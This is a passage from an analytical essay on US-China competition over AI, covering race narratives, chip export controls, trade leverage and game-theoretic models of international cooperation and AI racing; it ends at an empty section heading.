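Defenders of the race story reply that the rivalry is real whatever one calls it. He and Heeks note that China's armed forces are preparing for what they call "intelligentized warfare", and the Pentagon has its own plans for AI on the battlefield. Scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a label for AI overall, because AI is a general-purpose technology, but they agree that the competition could include an arms race in military uses (*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025)). The rivalry is also commercial. The Chinese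 chatbot DeepSeek became the most downloaded mobile app in 140 markets, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The story is told in China as well. Zeng, whom He and Heeks cite, argues that the central government there presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments and companies.

The reply rebuts the claim that the competition is imaginary, but it does not show that one side can win for good. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, two philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, call "AI race" a misnomer partly because one country's use of a model need not stop another from using it (*Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, 2026). In an ordinary commercial rivalry, third countries can buy from both sides and play one off against the other. They have to pick a side early only if someone is about to win for good, which is the part of the race narrative with the least evidence.

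### Do the stories work?

The evidence is thin, and most of it concerns those who tell the narratives. For instance, *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) reconstructs the narratives of the United States, China and the EU. He and Heeks found little analysis of how countries in the Global South perceive the cold-war narrative. The studies below measure what publics think or what governments write, and none traces a government's decision to join a coalition to a narrative.

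The closest thing to a direct test is a survey experiment on Americans in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019). The researchers told all participants that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. They then randomly assigned some to read a short news article with one of three messages: that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war (quoting Elon Musk), or that it could lead to such a war and humanity should use AI for the common good (quoting Stephen Hawking). Afterwards, participants gave their views on military investment in AI and on cooperation with China.

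The call to stay ahead did little to change participants' minds. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, lowering agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent. The Hawking article gave much the same warning but had no comparable effect, so the result may depend on the messenger or on chance. The experiment also can't show the effect of the race story by itself, because even the comparison group had read that a race was starting. Its most useful finding may be that participants mostly did not see military investment and cooperation as alternatives, since their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05).

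In a poll by America's New Majority Project, a partisan group, however, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33 per cent, still a minority, after respondents had considered the threat of Chinese leadership in AI. The pollsters describe this as a 14 per cent increase on the first answer. But they asked the same people twice and had no comparison group, so some respondents may have changed their answers because they guessed what the pollsters wanted.

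Believing in a threat does not necessarily make people want to race. In Pew Research Center's survey of 3,488 American adults, 36 per cent thought China was ahead in AI and only 12 per cent thought the United States led. Yet fewer than half considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people judged packages of AI rules whose features varied at random. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. This suggests that the shared-danger story, with its call for joint control, would appeal more to people in the countries the great powers are courting than to people in the great powers themselves, though it does not show that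 any such story caused these preferences.

J.P. Singh and his team compared AI strategies from more than 70 countries using topic modelling, a statistical method for finding groups of words that occur together. EU members clustered around balancing competitiveness with ethical and social concerns, and Latin American countries around building on their existing digital systems. China and the United States did not cluster with any other state, Singh writes in *AI's shadow global governance* (Arab News). If smaller countries had adopted a great power's story wholesale, their strategies should look more like that power's. But governments write these strategies to plan domestic policy, and a country could share Washington's view of China without copying US research policy.

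China's narrative best matches what other governments were already writing. African strategies present AI first as a chance for development and generally put risk second, according to *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026). Nigeria ties AI to its hope of becoming a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. DFRLab's *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (2026) sees alignment with China's framing in states such as Ethiopia, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, and says that Chinese narratives gain legitimacy by deliberately reflecting what developing countries want. These governments may therefore be influencing China's narrative, rather than the other way round. Expressing an ambition they already had helps Beijing lead them on that subject but gives it little power to change their minds on others.

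Smaller powers can also promote their own narratives. South Korea helped found Pax Silica, yet its president's chief AI adviser has promoted a "sovereign AI" strategy as a model for countries wary of both superpowers, according to He and Heeks. The adviser presents dependence on either Washington or Beijing as the danger and South Korea as the alternative supplier.

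## What the great powers offer and what they can withhold

South Korea's presidential adviser warned that a country that depends on one supplier for its AI may have to grant that supplier favours unrelated to AI. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how such pressure works.

### Influence through trade

Hirschman distinguished two ways trade makes a state more powerful. The first, which he called the supply effect, is that imports provide goods a state needs for war. The second, the influence effect, is that each government can threaten to stop the trade. The threat is stronger the more the partner gains from the trade, and the longer and more painful it would be for the partner to adjust to losing it. Companies and regions that depend on the trade also lobby for good relations with the supplier.

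His main case was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. In 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied less than 2 per cent of Germany's imports. Ending the trade would have been disastrous for Bulgarian farmers but only a minor problem for Germany. Germany had often paid more than the world price, which made it harder for the farmers to give up the German market. A generous offer can therefore give a supplier more power than a less generous one, because the partner has more to lose.

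Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended this reasoning from pairs of countries to networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). In many global networks, most traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). In 2012, for example, the Belgian company SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions and American pressure. Farrell and Newman's example of the panopticon effect, cited in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025), is American power to gather information from the internet.

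A chokepoint lets a state pressure countries that buy little from it directly. The United States claims control over advanced chips made abroad if their makers use American technology, so it can stop a Taiwanese factory from supplying a Chinese customer.

### Equal benefits, unequal exits

An example with invented numbers shows why the cost of leaving matters separately from the benefit of staying. Suppose a health ministry can get the same AI service, worth $100 million a year, from either of two suppliers. Supplier A runs the service in its own cloud and stores hospital records in its own format. Supplier B gives the ministry a model that can run on any suitable computer. If a supplier leaves, the ministry's loss is:

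loss = (annual benefit × years without the service) + cost of moving

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Annual benefit | $100 million | $100 million |
| Time to replace the service | 2 years | 3 months |
| Cost of moving | $80 million | $10 million |
| Loss if the supplier leaves | $280 million | $35 million |

While the service runs, the ministry has no reason to prefer either supplier. But if A threatens to leave, the ministry is better off accepting any demand that costs it less than $280 million. The same threat from B could win only an eighth as much. If the ministry could keep using B's model after a quarrel, B's threat would be weaker still, since the ministry would lose only later improvements.

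The ministry can also prepare a backup system. If that cut the time needed to replace A from two years to six months, the ministry's loss would fall to $130 million. A would also lose revenue by leaving. If that revenue is $60 million a year, the ministry may doubt that A would leave over a minor dispute.

### Chips in exchange for alignment

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration set out what most countries would have to do to buy American AI chips in large numbers. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies use to train and run AI models. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the terms of this AI Diffusion Rule:

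- Eighteen close allies and partners could buy without restriction.
- Other countries, apart from those the United States considered a security concern, could buy the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs each.
- A government that aligned its export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States could double that to 100,000.
- A company from one of these countries that met strict security standards could apply to buy up to 320,000 over two years.
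- Orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs needed no licence and did not count towards a country's limit.

The administration was offering a government 50,000 chips, but only if that government changed its policies. That requirement would have passed the duties test more clearly than anything in the Pax Silica Declaration.

The offer lasted until May 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, announced that it would not enforce the rule. Companies and partner governments had protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026. A government that had begun to align its export controls to get the larger quota would have lost that prospect after four months.

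The withdrawal also caused confusion about who could buy which chips. Quartz (2026) described a possible gap through which Chinese AI companies could have bought advanced Nvidia chips for subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS replied in guidance dated 31 May 2026 that exporters had needed a licence to supply such companies since before the Diffusion Rule, and still did.

The Trump administration prefers to export AI technology in packages. Under an executive order of July 2025, the Commerce Department invites groups of American companies to propose packages that combine chips, cloud services, models, security and applications, and the government can help finance the ones it selects. A country that buys a whole package doesn't have to make the parts work together itself, but it may find them harder to replace one at a time, which would make it more dependent on its American suppliers.

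### The Gulf deals

The largest American offers have gone to the Gulf. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. The UAE agreed to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to bring its security rules closer to American ones. It had already promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion. Both pledges cover many industries besides AI and may not be fulfilled.

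The chips came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, or their equivalent, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

The UAE then received much better terms. On 10 July 2026 BIS moved it out of two groups of countries under tighter controls and into a more favoured one. Freifeld reported for Reuters that G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies operating in the UAE, including Amazon, Apple and xAI, no longer need licences for AI chips there. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that BIS approves particular organisations for advanced chips, not the UAE as a whole. This gives Washington more precise control than a national quota would, because it could presumably withdraw one company's approval without punishing the whole country.

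Most of the reasons BIS gave for easing export controls for the UAE had little to do with AI. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's status as a major defence partner and its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, an American military operation. This is unusually direct evidence that the United States uses access to AI technology to reward military alignment. BIS also cited the UAE's commitments to protect American technology, so the reward was partly for conduct related to the chips.

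The dependence here is less one-sided than Bulgaria's was, because the UAE needs American chips but American companies also want its energy and money. In March 2026, Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, announced that Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala would join SoftBank and Singapore's Temasek in an American-run investment consortium for energy and minerals, according to Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026). He said the participants together managed as much as $1 trillion, though that does not commit them to investing it.

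### Project money and the Panama pilot

The American contribution to that consortium was to be the proposed $250 million Pax Silica Fund. Helberg was open about the purpose of such spending, and spoke of using economics "as a tool to achieve strategic outcomes" at an event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A New Wave of Foreign Assistance*.

The most concrete project is a cargo-checking system that the U.S. State Department wants to test in Panama. The department's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* invited American companies, universities and non-profits to apply for about $50 million, "pending availability of funds". The winner would build software that combines shipping records, invoices and X-ray images, uses AI to look for anomalies, and keeps a cryptographically signed history of each shipment. Goods that passed would go through a "Fast Lane" at customs.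 The department presents this as an alternative to a rival's logistics platform, almost certainly LOGINK, which the Chinese government supports.

Panama could benefit, since faster customs checks save traders money. The project could also give the United States something like Farrell and Newman's panopticon. A system that follows chips and minerals from the mine to the data centre would be very useful for enforcing export controls. Bureaucracy Times notes that the plans leave open who would have access to the data. The system could also become a chokepoint if shippers came to depend on the Fast Lane and then lost their place in it.

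So far there is little to depend on. As of 17 November 2026, Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmation that a winner had been chosen or that work had started. The public listing put the programme's estimated funding at $0, although the State Department had proposed up to $50 million.

The department's list of 21 priority economies for the project includes Kazakhstan and Indonesia, both founders of WAICO. The application deadline was 20 August, six days after Reuters reported on the draft letter telling partners to choose between the two coalitions. Some American officials were therefore considering whether to exclude such countries while others in the same department were preparing to help them.

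### The November 2026 rule

Washington has more power from the chip sales it can block than from the money it can give. Chinese companies had got around American export controls by renting chips in other countries' data centres instead of buying them. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Sellers now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries.

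BIS sets the limit for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them, a small number for a company training an advanced model. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work across linked data centres, and those that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence.

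BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it saw a risk that buyers there would pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

BIS seems to have based the rule on where chips leak rather than on which coalition a country had joined. Three of the five countries, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, helped to found WAICO, but South Africa and Senegal also founded it and are not covered. Membership of the American coalition did not protect Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica. BIS dated its announcement of the rule 15 November, the day Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration. The UAE, which signed the same declaration, had left one of the restricted groups four months earlier.

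The effects were quick. Dell and Supermicro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let them ship their servers, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. An executive at a cloud provider said nobody knew how to apply for the new licence and described "sheer chaos in the region". Banks stopped about $500 million of credit, twice the size of the proposed Pax Silica Fund, for a project by Aolani, a Singapore company that planned to supply computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. No one yet knows how long the stoppage will last.

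### Cheap models, training and weather warnings

China's offer starts with price. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 as an open-weight (downloadable) model. Chatham House notes that it costs much less to run than the leading American models and came close to them on one ranking. Alibaba's Qwen models have had nearly a billion downloads. One developer may account for many of these, but the number suggests that Chinese models have spread widely.

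China also offers training, infrastructure and services. Besides the 5,000 training places, Xi promised 30 countries access to an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. Vaknin argues that these offers reinforce one another. When a country's universities and companies build applications on Chinese models and train their staff to use them, changing suppliers becomes more expensive. Hirschman made a similar point about people with a stake in the trade. For example, an engineer who has spent three years learning to adapt Qwen has a reason to want the ministry to keep using it.

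On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American firms including Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese open-weight models, and warned that removing them later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs were arguing for restrictions, so they had a reason to stress the difficulty. But if they are even roughly right, Chinese models are hard for anyone to stop using once they have adopted them.

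A supplier does not gain leverage just because its customers would find it hard to leave, though. In Hirschman's account, power comes from being able to interrupt the trade, and Beijing has no way to take back a model that Airbnb has already downloaded. The chairs' warning would matter most if users found a hidden security flaw, or if the US government ordered companies to remove the models, in which case Washington rather than Beijing would cause the disruption.

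### What a supplier can take back

| Offer | What the supplier can stop | What the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | New deliveries, replacements, software updates | Chips already installed |
| Cloud computing, or a model used online | Access, immediately | Its own data, if it has copies |
| A downloaded model | Later versions and technical help | The model |
| Training | Future places | Skills, mostly in the supplier's tools |

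A commentary in Caixin Global similarly argues that governments can count chips and stop them at a border, but no one can recall released weights or police every developer who uses them. It predicts that AI hardware will split into two systems while models continue to cross between them.

American offers therefore create dependence that a government can exploit more easily. A country that rents American cloud services could lose them in a day. A country that owns American chips has more time, since the chips keep working, but it will fall behind if it can't buy the next generation.

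A government that downloads a Chinese model can still be vulnerable to American export controls, because it needs chips to run the model. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model. Even if a user compresses each one to half a byte, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, and an H100 chip holds 80. The user would need at least 18 of these chips just to load the model, and many more to serve a large number of people. Many countries would have to buy the chips from American companies or rent time on someone else's.

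China may also be moving towards offers that it can withdraw. In October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need permission to install restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. If the ministry applied the controls strictly, more foreign users would have to rely on access that a Chinese company could cut off.

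That may not be the aim, since the ministry says that it wants to prevent misuse and that most AI technology will remain free to export. The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. It is milder than it might have been, given earlier talks about whether to allow foreign downloads at all. Even so, it would give Beijing a say over future releases, which are valuable because models improve so quickly.

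### Where leverage breaks

Hirschman's threat works only while the partner has no alternative. Substitutes for AI models are easy to find. American companies also release open-weight models, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5, so a country that lost access to new Chinese models could switch to these with some effort. Advanced chips are much harder to replace. Beijing has pushed its companies to use domestic chips, yet TechSpot reports that the leading Chinese laboratories still rely heavily on Nvidia, especially in the early stages of training. American leverage over chips is strong for now, but every use of it gives China and other buyers another reason to pay for an alternative. If China learned to make the most advanced lithography machines, the chokepoint would disappear.

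Smuggling weakens the controls in the meantime. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of the evidence is that the value of servers China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records as exports to China. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country that made it, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure.

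The mismatch alone does not prove smuggling, since the trade category also covers ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues answer that the machines recorded from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price they think only AI servers reach. This inference is reasonable, but the 1.5-gigawatt estimate rests partly on private data that their company sells. They also point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

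Price also limits a supplier's influence. A supplier that wants influence has to offer better terms than its rivals, as Germany did when it overpaid Bulgarian farmers, and this can become expensive. China's cheapest offer, a free model, also gives it the least power to threaten anyone. The United States can attach more conditions to its chips because buyers have few alternatives, but those conditions make the chips less attractive. A government that faces licences, reporting duties and the risk of a sudden cutoff may accept a slower chip from another supplier.

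Finally, suppliers need customers. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, although some of that came from sales in Taiwan and China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for selling to Chinese companies because this would deepen their dependence on American technology. His argument is consistent with Hirschman's theory, but it works only if Washington is prepared to cut off the sales later, and Nvidia will resist that more as it earns more from them. The government has also hesitated. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse certain chip sales to China and began to judge them case by case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. American companies also keep their exemption in the five countries where others now need a licence, so the rule protects some of Nvidia's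 largest customers while restricting their foreign competitors.

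## Why enlightened self-interest may not sustain cooperation

Much of the hope for AI diplomacy depends on enlightened self-interest, which means giving up a gain now because cooperation benefits the same actor more over time. A great power that cuts off its customers gives them a reason to buy elsewhere, and one that rushes dangerous AI into use may suffer from any accident that follows. In both cases, it might do better in the long run by holding back.

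### The optimistic argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. AI creates dangers that all countries share, such as a system nobody can control or a virus that a terrorist designs with AI's help.
2. Over time, each great power would gain more from restraint than from rivalry.
3. Their leaders can see this.
4. They will therefore cooperate, whether or not they like each other.

In *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville found this way of thinking, "interest rightly understood", everywhere in the United States of the 1830s. An American, he wrote, would "sacrifice a portion of his private interests to preserve the rest", while Europeans tried to keep everything and often lost it all. He did not consider the principle lofty. It seldom led people to heroism, but it did lead them to "daily small acts of self-denial" that an ordinary person could manage.

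Tocqueville was describing citizens who lived under one government, with courts to enforce their contracts, but no court can make a great power keep its word. The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) that cooperation could arise without such enforcement. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the same game against each other many times. The simplest entry, tit for tat, won both of his tournaments. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

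Only some AI problems pose shared dangers. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon says he thinks the United States and China could both want to keep AI-enabled weapons away from terrorists. On the supply of advanced chips, by contrast, each government sees the other as the danger. Enlightened self-interest is most likely to sustain cooperation on accidents and terrorism, so the rest of the argument concerns those.

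### How the future can enforce a promise

Axelrod's game was the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states have promised to test their most advanced models before releasing them, and each can keep the promise or cheat. There are four possible payoffs, shown here with the numbers Axelrod used:

| Payoff | What happens | Value |
|---|---|---|
| T (temptation) | A state cheats while the other keeps its promise | 5 |
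| R (reward) | Both keep the promise | 3 |
| P (punishment) | Both cheat | 1 |
| S (sucker's payoff) | A state keeps its promise while the other cheats | 0 |

If the two sides play only once, each scores higher by cheating, whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or cheats (1 instead of 0). Both therefore cheat and score 1, although they could each have scored 3 by cooperating.

Repetition can change this. Let δ be the value a government places today on a payoff of 1 in the next round, so that 0.9 means it cares almost as much about the next round as about this one. Suppose also that each side will answer any cheating by cheating for ever. The two choices are then worth:

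keep the promise: R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

cheat now: T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Keeping the promise is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With Axelrod's numbers, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so a government can keep its promise even if it values the next round only half as much as this one. The threshold for tit for tat is higher, about 0.67, because it forgives, and a cheater can exploit this by cheating every other round.

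The formula fits most of what Jervis (1978) expected in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*. Cooperation becomes more likely when each side gains little by exploiting the other (a low T), gains a lot from mutual cooperation (a high R) and does badly when both cheat (a low P). Jervis also considered how badly a side does when exploited (S). S does not appear in the formula because the formula assumes that each side already expects the other to cooperate, but it matters a great deal once they have doubts.

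### What makes the promise harder to keep

The leaders who make these decisions can lose office. Suppose a leader has a δ of 0.9 but an even chance of leaving office after each round, and cares only about payoffs received while in power. The effective δ is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is below the threshold, so the leader cheats even though the country would gain from cooperation. This is an extreme case, since real leaders may also care about their party or their reputation.

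States may also care about how they do compared with a rival, because a rival can turn wealth into weapons. The political scientist Joseph Grieco made this argument about relative gains in 1988 against optimists about cooperation. Suppose each side subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own. Each side now gets 1.5 if both keep the promise and 0.5 if both cheat. A side that cheats alone still gets 5, because the victim gets nothing. The threshold rises to 3.5/4.5, or 0.78. If each side subtracts all of the other's payoff, keeping the promise together is worth no more than cheating together, and the threshold rises to 1, which no government that discounts the future at all can reach.

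Governments mind a rival's gains more than a friend's. A government with a discount factor (δ) of 0.7 would keep a promise to a friend, where the threshold is 0.5, but break the same promise to a rival, where the threshold is 0.78. Long-run interest can therefore sustain cooperation within a coalition while failing to sustain it between Washington and Beijing, which gives both governments a reason to put their diplomatic effort into recruiting partners.

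Coalitions have their own weakness, however, because a small partner can do little to hurt a great power by retaliating. If retaliation lowers the great power's payoff only from 3 to 2.5, its threshold is 0.8, about as high as between rivals. Britain may have been in this position when the United States reportedly suspended their technology agreement.

Retaliation also depends on detecting the cheating. If a cheater collects 5 for three rounds before the other side responds, cooperation requires δ³ ≥ 0.5, so δ must reach 0.79. Detection is difficult with AI because governments can't count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes current measurements as imprecise and often wrong. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests tracking advanced chips instead, to reduce the "dark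 compute" that nobody can account for. But Chatham House argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights and training. It also sees no incentive for the United States to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home.

Finally, AI may increase the reward for cheating. If a lead in AI raised that reward, T, from 5 to 15, the threshold for cooperation would rise to 12/14, or 0.86. The two sides would then do better on average by taking turns cheating than by cooperating steadily, but neither would let the other cheat first.

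| Situation | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| Axelrod's payoffs, with immediate and permanent retaliation | 0.50 |
| Each side subtracts half of the rival's payoff | 0.78 |
| Cheating goes unpunished for three rounds | 0.79 |
| An AI lead raises T to 15 | 0.86 |
| Each side subtracts half, and cheating goes unpunished for three rounds | 0.92 |
| Each side subtracts all of the rival's payoff | 1.00 |

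The table shows that the problems add up. A government with a δ of 0.9 could keep cooperating despite a moderate concern for relative gains or slow detection, but not both. Because the payoffs are invented, the table cannot show how likely cooperation is.

More patience would not solve everything either, because states have to agree on terms before they can enforce them. According to Wikisum, an archive of class notes, Fearon argued in 1998 that expecting to deal with each other for a long time can make states hold out for a better deal. The United States and China might agree that testing is wise and still spend years arguing about whose laboratories inspectors should visit.

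### A lead that ends the game

In the cases so far, the injured side could eventually punish a cheater. But it could not punish a state whose cheating had won it a decisive lead. If that state could collect 5 in every later round, it would not settle for 3, however patient it was. A patient government would be more tempted to cheat than an impatient one, because it would value those later gains more.

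Suppose cheating has only a chance q of producing such a lead, and otherwise brings permanent retaliation. With Axelrod's payoffs, cooperation then requires δ ≥ 0.5/(1 − q). A one-in-four chance raises the threshold to 0.67. If the chance is one in two or higher, cooperation is impossible.

Fear that a rival will gain a lead in AI can also wreck a bargain before anyone cheats. James Fearon described the underlying commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). If one side will later have both the power and the motive to break a bargain, the other side cannot rely on that bargain now. Robert Powell developed the idea in 2006, showing that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power.

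Suppose two states share something worth 10 a year for ten years. If they fight today, each has an even chance of winning all of it and loses 10 in the fighting, so fighting is worth 40 to each (half of 100, minus 10). From next year, however, one of them will be strong enough to win nine times out of ten. Even if this rising state hands over the whole 10 this year, the weaker state can expect at most a tenth of the remaining 90 afterwards, for a total of 19. The rising state would promise 40 to avoid a war, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was stronger, so the weaker state does better by fighting now.

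A state that fears falling behind in AI has options other than war, such as sabotage, export controls or racing harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to doubt that it would attack. Leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But the danger would grow if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. Rivalry over AI could also make a crisis in Taiwan more likely to end in war, because of the chip factories there.

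Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built this kind of ending into a model for RAND, an American research institute. In every round two countries invest in AI, either at a normal pace or at a faster and riskier one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) may arrive in any round, and the game then stops. If each country commits to one pace throughout, going slowly is stable when:

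((1 − p)/p) × (gain from rushing − shared danger) < C − F

Here p is the chance that AGI does *not* arrive in a given round, C is what a country earns in the meantime if both go slowly, and F is what it earns if it rushes alone. The left-hand bracket has a weight of about 0.01 if AGI has a 1 per cent chance of arriving in each round, 0.25 at 20 per cent, and 1 at 50 per cent. As AGI comes closer, ordinary earnings matter less and the comparison between the prize and the danger matters more. Cooperation then gets harder if leaders think the prize is bigger than the danger, and easier if they think it is smaller.

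Repeated interaction may not help sustain cooperation at all. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a contest where the stable outcome of a single round is mutual sabotage. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Conditions for cooperation could appear only when the model includes shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

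Researchers also disagree about whether a slower approach to AGI would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the most dangerous because governments may misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Brundage argues that speed leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. Brundage's view seems more convincing unless racing states would be open with each other, and they have strong reasons to keep secrets.

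### The stag hunt

Contrary to the assumption so far, a state might not want to cheat even if it could get away with it. Babic and Wong compare AI competition to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who trusts the others has no reason to leave for a rabbit, because a share of the stag is worth more.

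Suppose two states get 4 each if both hold back from building superintelligence and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let b be the probability a state assigns to the other holding back. Holding back is then worth 4b, and racing is worth 3b + 2(1 − b), or 2 + b. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 4b ≥ 2 + b, so b must be at least two thirds. A state that is only 60 per cent sure the other will hold back will therefore race, even though both states do best when neither races.

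Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma requires punishment, because even a trusted partner will cheat, but in a stag hunt reassurance may be enough. Which game AI resembles depends mainly on how bad leaders think a disaster would be compared with how good winning would be.

Abraham and colleagues model the race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma when the shared danger is small and as a stag hunt, which they call a coordination game, when it is large. The dividing line is c = (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A is the payoff for reaching AGI first, B is the payoff for coming second, c is the harm from the shared danger, and x is a cautious country's chance of winning against one that rushes. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the dividing line is at c = 2.

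The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar result by considering how likely catastrophe is and how bad it would be. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the race becomes a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10 per cent. Some heads of AI companies have given estimates at least that high. But these executives do not negotiate treaties, and a government could share their estimate while valuing victory more highly.

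### The Manhattan Trap

The most ambitious use of the stag hunt is an argument against an American crash programme for superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept two assumptions that supporters of racing make. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, want above all to survive, and know what is at stake. They then argue that these same assumptions make racing self-defeating:

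- **War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project before it is finished.
- **Loss of control.** An AI system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it, and a race leaves less time to make the system safe.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

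A state would have to survive all three dangers to win. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would hold back if it trusted the other to do so.

They also argue that inspections need not be perfect. The worse racing is compared with mutual restraint, the less trust a state needs. If mutual restraint were worth 10 in the example above instead of 4, it would be enough for a state to be 22 per cent confident that the other side would show restraint.

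A rational government can still fall into the trap in one of the paper's own examples. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build. It would hold back only if inspections or diplomacy reduced the chance of China building to below 10 per cent.

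### Objections to the trap

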